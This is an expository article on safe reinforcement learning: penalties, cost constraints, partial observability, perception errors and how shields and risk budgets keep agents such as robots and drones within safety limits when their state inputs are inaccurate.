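# Safe reinforcement learning with shields, barrier functions and cost constraints, and its reliance on accurate state inputs

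## States, observations and safety limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, lists uses ranging from traffic signals and smart grids to robots and self-driving cars, but adds that most of this work is done only in simulation and does not consider safety.

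Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train and run reinforcement learning agents without breaking safety requirements. Its methods include four families. A shield checks each action against a list of allowed actions and blocks any that are not on it. A control barrier function, a tool from control engineering, corrects an action just enough to keep a machine inside a safe region. A cost constraint counts breaches of a safety requirement separately from reward and caps their average. A language-specified constraint uses a language model to turn a requirement written in ordinary text into a cost. In their standard forms, all four assume that the agent's information about the world is accurate. Sensors and perception software often supply information that is not fully accurate, and how much this matters depends on where each method uses that information.

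### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state is the set of facts about the world at one moment that determine what can happen next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), requires the state to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future, which is called the Markov property. For example, a drone's position alone is not a state if its next position also depends on its velocity.

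The same chapter has a small example that illustrates most of these terms. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty soda cans in an office. Its two states are high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the agent receives a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols, so the table uses invented values for them.

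| Battery | Action | Next battery state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.9 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after running flat and a rescue | 0.1 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives the probability of taking each action. "Search when high, recharge when low" is one policy. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards weigh less. The value V of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, the policy just mentioned gives two equations:

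V(low) = 0.9 × V(high)

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(high) + 0.2 × V(low)]

Their solution is V(high) = 16.95 and V(low) = 15.25.

Anyone who has the table can solve such equations directly, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to estimate values from experience. It must therefore explore, sometimes trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, notes that when outcomes are random, the agent must try each action many times to get a reliable estimate.

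### Why a penalty in the reward does not secure safety

The table already includes a penalty for running the battery flat, but the penalty of 3 is too small to make the robot careful. When the battery is low, recharging is worth 15.25. Searching once and then returning to the careful policy is worth 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 15.25) + 0.1 × (−3 + 0.9 × 16.95), which is 15.38. The best policy under this reward is therefore to search always, and the robot then runs flat about once every fifteen steps.

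A penalty above 4.3 reverses the choice, but that threshold depends on how risky the search is. If a low-battery search fails one time in a hundred rather than one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 47, and at one in a thousand, 474. The designer therefore needs to know the accident rate to set the penalty, but learning by trial and error is meant for problems where nobody has supplied such rates. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that suitable weights depend on transition probabilities that the learning problem treats as unknown.

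A very large penalty would work for this robot, because recharging removes the risk with little loss of reward. Where every useful action carries some risk, though, it produces an agent that does very little. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off on eight simulated navigation and speed-control tasks, training policies for each task with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. Policies trained with low weights broke the safety limit, those trained with high weights had poor returns, and the best weight differed strongly from task to task. Even with the weight selected as best for a given limit, policies sometimes exceeded it. In a task where a simulated robot pushes a box, the average cost was 11.9 against a limit of 10, and 28.1 against a limit of 25. According to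 *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), most researchers who use fixed weights in legged locomotion find them offline, by hand or by automated search.

A deeper difficulty is that the right weight may not exist. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. Suppose its reward is a weighted sum of the time spent in each place. If one room carries more weight, the best policy never returns to the other. If the rooms carry equal weight, a robot that neglects one scores as well as a robot that visits both. No choice of weights singles out the required behaviour, although a coin toss at every step would produce it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a related argument about deep learning in general in *Position*. A penalty weight sets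 how much performance to give up for a gain in safety but does not specify the required level of safety, so someone who relaxes the requirement can appear to be only tuning a parameter.

Neural networks add a further source of error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes that an agent penalised −100 for a collision may still collide if the reward it can reach afterwards is large enough, the penalty is on the wrong scale, or its value estimates are poor in situations it has rarely met.

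All of this concerns the policy at the end of training. During training the problem is simpler, because the agent learns from a penalty only after incurring it. To learn that a low-battery search fails one time in a hundred, the can-collecting robot needs several hundred such searches and will run flat in a few of them, which is tolerable when the task is collecting soda cans. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) separates methods that are safe only after learning has converged from methods that are safe throughout, and puts soft penalties in the first group. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that reinforcement learning alone guarantees safety neither during learning nor after deployment, with or without penalties.

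### Three meanings of "safe"

A designer who gives up on penalties has to state the safety requirement separately, and "safe" can mean several things. Gu and colleagues collect a number of definitions, one of which requires only that the agent can return to any state it has visited. Three meanings matter for the four families.

The strictest safety limit requires the system to stay within a set C of safe states, chosen in advance, so that sₜ ∈ C at every time step t. A single breach counts as a failure, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Examples include collision avoidance for cars and a case from Zhao and colleagues in which a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface.

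A weaker requirement allows a small probability δ of leaving. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

P(sₜ ∈ C for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

where T is the length of the run. The length matters a good deal. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving C at each step has a 63% chance of having left it at some point within a thousand steps, and over an unlimited run it will leave with near certainty. This is why designers usually state the probability for a finite horizon, such as the duration of a mission or the life of a battery.

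The third meaning concerns averages. The designer defines a cost c(s, a), a number separate from reward that records breaches, and requires that

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E denotes the average over all the runs that the policy could produce and d is the limit. An MDP with such a limit attached is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

A policy can meet one of these requirements and badly fail another. Suppose each step outside C has a cost of 1, without discounting, and the limit on average cost is 5 per run. One delivery robot spends five steps outside C on every run. Another stays inside C in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 500 steps outside in the remaining one. Both have an average cost of exactly 5 and so meet the limit, but the first robot never completes a run inside the safe set, while the second does so 99% of the time. *SteinGate* (2026) identifies the weakness of the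 average, which is that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that experimenters can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs. A rare catastrophe may well not occur in those runs.

A strict enough limit on the average cost does limit the probability of leaving C. With the same cost, any run that leaves C costs at least 1, so if the average is below 0.01, the probability of leaving is also below 0.01. A low probability of leaving does not guarantee a low average cost, as the second robot shows. Mestres and colleagues also note that the two formulations are not equivalent, although a suitable cost can make one imply the other.

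Control barrier functions and shields computed from a worst-case model of the environment are designed to keep the system in the safe set at all times. Shields computed from a probabilistic model are designed to bound the probability of leaving it. Methods built on the CMDP are designed to keep the average cost below a limit. Language-specified constraints usually have the same goal, since the text is converted into a cost.

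### When the agent cannot see the state

Each of these requirements refers to the true state, which we have so far assumed the agent can observe. Sutton and Barto make this simplification explicit in their opening chapter, where they assume that some preprocessing system supplies the state signal and concentrate on what to do with it. Much of safe reinforcement learning makes the same assumption. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) places the established cost-constrained algorithms in the fully observable setting.

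In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′. The observation may be noisy, biased or incomplete.

What the agent can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution b over the states it might be in, given everything observed so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b′:

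b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N

The sum predicts the state after the action, O reweights that prediction by how likely the observation is in each state, and N scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has an imperfect battery meter that reads "high" 90% of the time when the battery is high and 20% of the time when it is low. The robot has just recharged, so its belief is 100% high. After one search, the prediction from the table is 0.8 high and 0.2 low. If the meter then reads "low", the robot multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of that reading, which gives weights of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for high and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for low. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.24, gives a belief of one third high and two thirds low. If the meter had read "high", the weights would have been 0.72 and 0.04, and the belief about 95%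 high and 5% low.

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so an agent can treat it as the state of a new, larger MDP. The belief is a single number when there are two states and a list of 999 numbers when there are a thousand, and exact solutions soon become impractical as the number of states grows.

Uncertainty about the state can also reduce the reward that a robot collects while staying safe. A robot that sees its battery state can search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, so it never runs flat and collects 1.67 cans per step on average. A robot with the imperfect meter can never be certain after a search that the battery is still high. If it must never run flat, it has to recharge after every search, assuming the designer allows recharging at any time. It then collects one can per step on average, no more than it would by waiting.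 The loss of two thirds of a can per step results from conservatism, which means that a method forbids some useful and safe behaviour because the available information does not guarantee its safety.

A POMDP does not assume that the agent knows the state, but it does assume that the agent knows how its sensors err. If the observation function is wrong, the belief can be wrong too. Suppose a fault makes the meter read "high" 90% of the time whatever the battery's condition. A "high" reading after one search then carries no information, so the true chance of a low battery is still 20%, but an agent still using the old observation function would put it at 5%.

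### Several agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in the same environment. The next state depends on all their actions together, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and each agent may have its own reward and its own partial observation. For any one agent, the environment keeps changing because the others are still learning. Safety requirements can also apply to the group rather than to individual agents. Bista describes two drones that are each safe alone but unsafe together because they may collide or jam each other's signals. A minimum-distance requirement depends on both positions, so a drone that has perfect data on its own position but poor data on its neighbour's cannot determine whether it complies.

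## What "accurate state input" means and why a safety rule needs it

A safety rule is a function that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action or a list of allowed actions. Shields, barrier-function controllers and policies trained under a cost limit are all safety rules in this sense. The input is accurate if every fact about the true state that affects an action's safety can be determined from it. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use a stricter definition called perfect perception, which requires the perception software to recover the exact state from any observation that state produces. A delivery robot can act safely with less information, since it needs to know where the wall is but not what colour it is.

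In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated cars that had to stay in lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. All 54 scenarios were safe when the controllers received the true state, but only 9 were safe when the same controllers received estimates that neural networks had computed from camera images. Rain and fog could make the estimates worse, and in one scene the software failed to detect a nearby vehicle.

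An input can be inaccurate, incomplete or both. It is inaccurate if a value in it is wrong, for example if a sensor reports a wall at 3 metres when it is at 2. It is incomplete if every value is right but something that matters is missing, for example when a parked van hides a pedestrian from a car's camera. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, represent blind spots and hidden objects by leaving the unseen objects out of the list that the driving software receives. An engineer can state an error bound for the distance to the wall, but no bound on the reported distances covers a pedestrian who is not on the list. If the software treats an unreported pedestrian as absent, it turns an incomplete input into a false one.

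### Kinds of observation error

Random noise varies from one reading to the next. A laser rangefinder two metres from a wall might read 1.91, 2.12 and 1.98 metres. If each reading has a typical error of 10 cm and the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings has a typical error of 2 cm.

A constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount, so averaging does not reduce it. Drift is an error that grows with time or distance. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) tested both on a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own motors and motion sensors. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a constant sideways bias of 15 cm. A standard barrier-function controller, which treated the estimate as exact, kept the robot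 clear of two obstacles in 7 of 10 runs. On the left of the course, the bias led the robot into the first obstacle. On the right, the bias alone would have carried it past the second obstacle, but by then it had walked much further than it had estimated, and it hit that obstacle too.

Misclassification means that perception software picks the wrong category. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) includes a driving scenario in which the software misreads the status of a traffic light. Reporting a red light as green can't be slightly wrong in the way a distance estimate can.

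Aliasing occurs when several states produce the same or nearly the same observation. This can happen even if the sensor works perfectly, because the input is incomplete rather than wrong. For example, a beacon that measures only distance gives the same reading for a robot three metres to its left and one three metres to its right. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tests shields on a grid-navigation task in which 50 states share 3 observations.

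A delayed reading is correct but out of date. If a car travels at 15 metres per second and its software needs 0.2 seconds to process an image, a stationary obstacle ahead is three metres closer than the result indicates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) treats late detection of a hazard as a separate type of failure.

Finally, an attacker may choose the error that does the most harm, for example by transmitting false satellite signals so that a drone miscalculates its position as it passes a building. Engineers also plan for the most harmful error within some limit when there is no attacker, because a rule that withstands it will withstand every other error within that limit. Scarbro and Mangal ran their tests once with error rates drawn at random from a plausible range, and once with rates that an optimisation program had selected to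 cause as many failures as possible.

### The shared-input argument

Bad observations defeat a safety rule when three premises hold together:

1. Which actions are safe depends on the true state.
2. The rule's response depends only on its input.
3. Two different states can produce the same input and yet have no safe action in common.

Any action the rule takes on that input is then unsafe in at least one of the two states. The first two premises are standard in control theory. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, defines the safe set in terms of the true state, because only the true state has to be safe, but gives the controller only the estimated state.

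Suppose a robot is approaching a fork in a corridor, moving too fast to stop, and there is an obstacle in one of the two branches. The only safe action is to turn into the clear branch. But the robot's camera faces the sun, and the image shows that there is an obstacle but not which side it is on. Since the image is the same in both cases, the safety rule has to produce the same action in both, and in one of them the robot collides.

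A robot that chooses its direction at random can still collide. If it turns left with probability p, it collides with probability p when the obstacle is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, and one of these is at least a half. If the robot knows that the obstacle is on the left nine times out of ten, it can always turn right and collide in only 10% of cases. That may satisfy a limit on average cost, but it does not keep the robot in the safe set at all times.

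More generally, let A(s) be the set of safe actions in state s. A rule can respond safely to an input only if some action is in A(s) for every state s that could have produced that input. Some shields apply this test to a set of candidate states at run time. Checking the states two at a time is not enough. If the corridor splits into three branches and one is blocked, but the input doesn't show which, any two of the possible states share a safe branch, but no branch is safe in all three.

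### Stopping, remembering and looking again

The first premise fails if one action is safe everywhere. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the robot can always apply zero input. The robot at the fork could likewise brake, if it starts early enough. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. A rule designed for perfect observation would let it drive past the last point at which it could stop, because a robot that knew where the obstacle was could still turn away from it. The decisive mistake therefore happens before the fork, while driving straight ahead is still harmless in both states.

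Miao and colleagues rule out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution. A robot that always brakes does no useful work, and braking does not help an aeroplane in flight.

Memory weakens the second premise by enlarging the input. If the robot saw the obstacle on the left before the sun blinded its camera, the current image is ambiguous but the sequence of images is not. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, study such problems as games between a controller and its environment. A controller that can stay safe with full information needs only the current state to do so, but with partial information it may need memory. The argument then applies to histories instead of single observations, since the controller must act the same way after any two histories that look alike to it. Randomising does not help here either, because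 wherever a randomised strategy stays safe with probability 1, some deterministic strategy is certain to stay safe.

How far memory helps depends on the kind of error. In the tiger problem, a POMDP that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) analyse, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Over an unlimited horizon, the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. By Bayes' rule the agent is then 97% sure, since 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, and it opens the tiger's door 3% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three would reduce this to 0.5%, but no amount of listening would reduce it to zero. If the agent's microphone had the same fault as the can-collecting robot's battery meter, its readings would not depend on where the tiger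 is, and listening would not help.

An agent can also learn about its state by moving. In *New perspectives on output feedback stabilization at an unobservable target*, Brivadis, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) study the related problem of steering a system to a target point. In one of their examples, the controller sets the velocity of a system at position x, and the sensor reports only x², which gives the distance from the target but not the side. While the system stands still, x and −x are indistinguishable. When it moves right, the reading starts to fall if the target is on that side and to rise otherwise. They also prove that if no input can distinguish two states, the controller can reach the target from both only if a single input works for both, which is a counterpart of the shared-input argument.

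Better or additional sensors can remove the third premise. A rangefinder would locate the obstacle even with the sun shining into the camera. A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Piazzoni and colleagues note that dark surfaces can degrade laser sensing, while metallic objects can degrade radar. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. But if heavy snow blinds both of them in one case in ten thousand, the joint rate is at least a hundred times higher.

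According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), checking a self-driving system without further assumptions would take more than a billion hours of driving. The paper avoids this by assuming that the errors of different sensors are approximately independent, arguing that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. The assumption also has to hold in bad weather, when several sensors may deteriorate at once.

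### When a safety margin is enough

A simpler remedy for many errors is to allow only actions that are safe in every state the estimate could represent. For example, suppose a robot may move forward by any distance shorter than its distance from a wall, and its estimate of that distance can be off by up to 10 cm. If the estimate is 2 metres, the wall is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres away, and any movement shorter than 1.9 metres is safe. The robot therefore subtracts 10 cm from its estimate, which gives up at most 20 cm of safe movement.

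This works because the sets of safe actions change gradually and are nested, so any action that is safe with a near wall is also safe with a more distant one. The rule can therefore use the riskiest state consistent with the observation. Miao and colleagues used this approach to correct their camera-based controllers. It made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the corrected journeys took only 2.8% longer on average.

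At the fork, neither state is riskier. The safe action switches abruptly from right to left, and nothing in between is safe. Whether a real obstacle creates a fork depends on how much room there is. Suppose a robot must keep at least 60 cm from an obstacle's centre, and the corridor lets it move up to 60 cm to either side of the centre line. If the obstacle is 5 cm left of the line, the robot can pass only on the right, and if it is 5 cm right, only on the left. With a possible error of 10 cm, the robot may have no choice that is certain to be safe, and a larger margin around the obstacle would close both passages. If the corridor is 10 cm wider on each side, the robot can pass 70 cm to the right of the line, which is safe in both cases.

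Rober and colleagues saw this indecision in simulations of controllers that look for one action that is safe at every possible position. The controllers had trouble choosing a side, and the robot often arrived late or ran out of time.

### How small errors accumulate

If a robot misreads its state in 5% of steps, independently each time, and every misreading is fatal, it survives 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance of surviving 20 steps, its error rate could be only about 0.5% per step.

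Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee of the same form for their shield. At the strictest setting they tested, the shield allows an action only if it is at least 95% likely to be acceptable in the true state. Their aircraft-taxiing task lasts 20 steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is again 0.95²⁰, though the actual probability can be higher.

One reason is that most misreadings are not fatal. If only one in ten happens where it would be fatal, the chance of surviving 20 steps rises to about 90%. In the intersection model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, a perception failure leads to an accident only if the driving software also mishandles the same hazard.

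The independence assumption also has a large effect. If fog covers the lens throughout one run in twenty and never in the others, the robot still misreads 5% of steps overall, but all the misreadings fall in the foggy runs, so it survives 95% of runs. If a 20-step route instead passes one glass door that the sensor never detects, the robot again misreads 5% of steps but fails on every run. The same error rate can therefore produce any survival rate from 0 to 95%. The 36% figure holds only if the chance of a misreading is 5% at every step, regardless of what happened before.

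A persistent bias repeats the same error at every step. A 15 cm bias is harmless while the robot has more than 15 cm of clearance, but it can cause a collision every time the robot passes the same narrow point.

Persistent errors are also more dangerous than independent ones when a single misreading is harmless. If an accident takes three misreadings in a row, independent errors at a rate of 5% cause an accident in about 0.2% of 20-step runs, while the fogged lens still causes one in 5% of runs. Driving is often closer to this case. *The missing link* (2021) describes how rain or snow can make software misplace an oncoming car in repeated frames, estimate the car's speed wrongly, and make a dangerous left turn. Piazzoni and colleagues made simulated cars lose track of the vehicle ahead for intervals of different lengths, and found that the length of the gaps mattered much more than the average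 detection rate. Ravichandran and colleagues expect a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment to be hard to detect at the next, so they use cautious detection probabilities in their safety guarantee.

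## Shields: blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield is a safety filter that maps each state to a list of allowed actions. Software computes the lists from a model of the system and a formal safety requirement, usually before the agent takes its first action. Even when its input is the true state, a shield must block more than the actions that do immediate harm, because other actions can lead to states where harm is unavoidable, as driving straight ahead did for the robot approaching the fork.

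### From a written requirement to a list of actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the construction for reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and has to learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

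The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the formula

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

requires that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the behaviour one step at a time and enters an error state when a breach occurs. This automaton has to count the seconds since the valve last changed, so the allowed actions depend on that count as well as on the water level. The method covers requirements whose every breach shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not one of them, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.

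The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. For the tank, it gives an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second. It leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn but which does not affect safety. An abstraction must allow every behaviour that can occur, though it may also allow some that never does.

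The software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a safety game. At each step the agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks any response that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if it never enters an error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action if all its possible results lie in that region. The tank's game has 602 states. Its shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out.

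Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaches the requirement, and that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the abstraction could then force a breach. Both results depend on the abstraction. If the shield detects behaviour that the abstraction rules out, such as a tank filling at 3 litres per second, the game is treated as won under the construction, and the shield allows every action from then on.

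### A small grid worked by hand

Suppose a robot boat drifts east on a river with three lanes. Each step carries it one column further, and it can steer north, go straight or steer south. Steering normally moves it one lane, but a gust can push it two. The banks stop it from going past the outer lanes. In column 4, rocks fill the north and middle lanes, and beyond column 4 the water is open.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard algorithm, which works backwards from the unsafe states, here the rocks. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state in which every action could lead into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the north lane of column 3, going straight hits a rock, and so does steering south unless a gust helps. No action is certain to avoid the rocks, so the algorithm adds this cell. In the middle lane, steering south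 reaches the clear lane with or without a gust. In column 2, every lane has an action that is certain to avoid the north lane of column 3, so the algorithm stops. The following table shows the resulting shield.

| Lane | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | any action | south | none | rock |
| Middle | any action | straight, south | south | rock |
| South | any action | straight, south | straight, south | clear |

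In the north lane of column 2, the shield blocks going straight, two steps before the rocks. In the south lane, it blocks steering north because a gust could carry the boat across to the north lane. In the north lane of column 3, the shield is stuck, meaning it allows no action. A boat that starts in column 1 and obeys the shield never reaches that position.

### A list beforehand or a correction afterwards

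A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is easy to combine with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as input. If it acts after, it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so the agent can be any program, including an already trained policy.

When a shield replaces an agent's action, learning becomes harder because the reward comes from an action the agent did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the agent for the blocked action or assigning the replacement's reward to the blocked action. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent,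 only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

Shielded agents often learn faster, but they can come to depend on the shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielding improved performance during training in every case. In most experiments, however, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the agent was penalized for blocked actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, and it needs accurate state information for as long as the agent operates.

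### Allowing a small risk

The boat's shield treats a one-in-a-million gust the same as a daily one. Where no action is completely safe, such a shield has no action it can allow. A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities to allow actions whose risk is small enough.

Let V(s) be the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the lowest probability achievable after taking action a there. V is 1 in an unsafe state. In every other state,

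Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over the next states s′

V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) among the available actions

The shield allows action a in state s if Q(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose a gust occurs in 10% of the boat's turns. In the north lane of column 3, steering south fails 90% of the time and the other actions always fail, so V is 0.9. From the south lane of column 2, steering north leads to that north-lane cell with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the middle lane, from which the boat can still escape. The Q of steering north is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A shield with λ = 0.1 allows this action, but one with λ = 0.05 blocks it.

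*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushed off course 5% of the time. The shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps. An unshielded agent learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. Shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% still let the drone fly between the buildings, but slightly farther from the walls. A shield with a threshold of zero forced it to fly around them, which lowered the final reward. The agents with 3% and 5% thresholds also learned faster than the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of zero.

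Könighofer and colleagues mainly use a threshold relative to the safest available action. Their shield allows action a if δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.8, for example, an action may be up to 1.25 times as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the shield never blocks every action, but an allowed action can still be very risky. In the south lane of column 2, where going straight carries no risk, this shield blocks the turn north with its 9% risk. In the north lane of column 3, it allows the turn south with its 90% risk, and even allows the boat to sail straight onto the rock, because 0.8 × 1 is less than 0.9.

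They also describe a compromise: apply the absolute threshold λ, but if it would block every action, allow only the safest one. To save computing time, their shield calculates risks only a limited number of steps ahead. If that number is too small, the agent can end up in a state where every action is dangerous. For example, a shield that calculated risks only one step ahead would allow every action in column 2, because no rock is within reach.

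### How the risk adds up over a run

Small risks per action build up over a run, as small error rates do. In their 2025 paper on conformal shielding, Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for agents that know the true state. If the shield allows only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ λ, and is never stuck in a state that the agent can reach, then

P(failure within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Q(s, a) includes the probability of failing immediately, so this probability is at most λ at every step. With λ = 0.01, the bound on the probability of failure is 18% over 20 steps and 63% over 100.

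Some systems reach this bound. Suppose a drone can fly through a gap with a 1% chance of crashing, or take a detour with no risk. After one flight through the gap, it could take the detour on every later trip, so Q for the gap is exactly 0.01, and a shield with λ = 0.01 allows the gap every time. A drone that always flies through the gap has a 63% chance of crashing within 100 trips.

The condition that the shield is never stuck can fail, because Q is an average over the possible next states, and one of them can be far worse than the average. With λ = 0.1, the shield lets the boat turn north from the south lane of column 2. If a gust then carries it to the north lane of column 3, the shield is stuck and the risk at the next step is 90%. If the shield allows the safest action whenever it is stuck, a slightly weaker bound of n × λ still holds, provided that it is not stuck at the start. This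 is because an allowed action raises the lowest achievable probability of failure by at most λ on average, and the safest action does not raise it. For λ = 0.01, the bound is 20% over 20 steps, but over 100 steps it reaches 100% and is uninformative.

A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a crash over 100 trips can set λ to about 0.0001. The drone can then never use the gap, even though using it once and taking the detour on the other 99 trips would meet the requirement.

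### Risk budgets

A shield that permits one flight through the gap must track the risk already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a full record of the past is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut that always ends in failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

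When the robot heads for the shortcut in the left room, a shield cannot determine from the robot's history what it would have done in the right room. Blocking either shortcut interferes with a safe policy, but blocking neither allows the unsafe policy. Therefore, no shield for this system can guarantee the limit without interfering with a safe policy. This conflict does not arise when the limit is zero, because any policy that uses either shortcut is then unsafe.

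In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) have the agent supply the missing information. Their shield adds to each state a risk budget, the probability of failure still permitted from that state on. With each action, the agent declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and each amount must be at least V for its state. In the two-room case, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5 and might assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right one before the coin lands. It may then use the shortcut in the left room but not in the right one.

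The probability of failure then stays below the limit over a run of any length, both during and after training. To ensure this, the researchers compute V with a method that can only overestimate it, because the usual iterative calculation approaches V from below and understates the risk if it stops early. In six simulated environments, the shielded agents met their limits throughout training. One environment was a version of Pac-Man with a 1% limit on the risk of being caught, where the shield used a model that ignored the coins and had more than 100,000 states. Two cost-constrained algorithms also appeared to learn the limits, but neither earned good rewards in every environment. The shielded agents learned more slowly than an unshielded one, especially in two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too risky.

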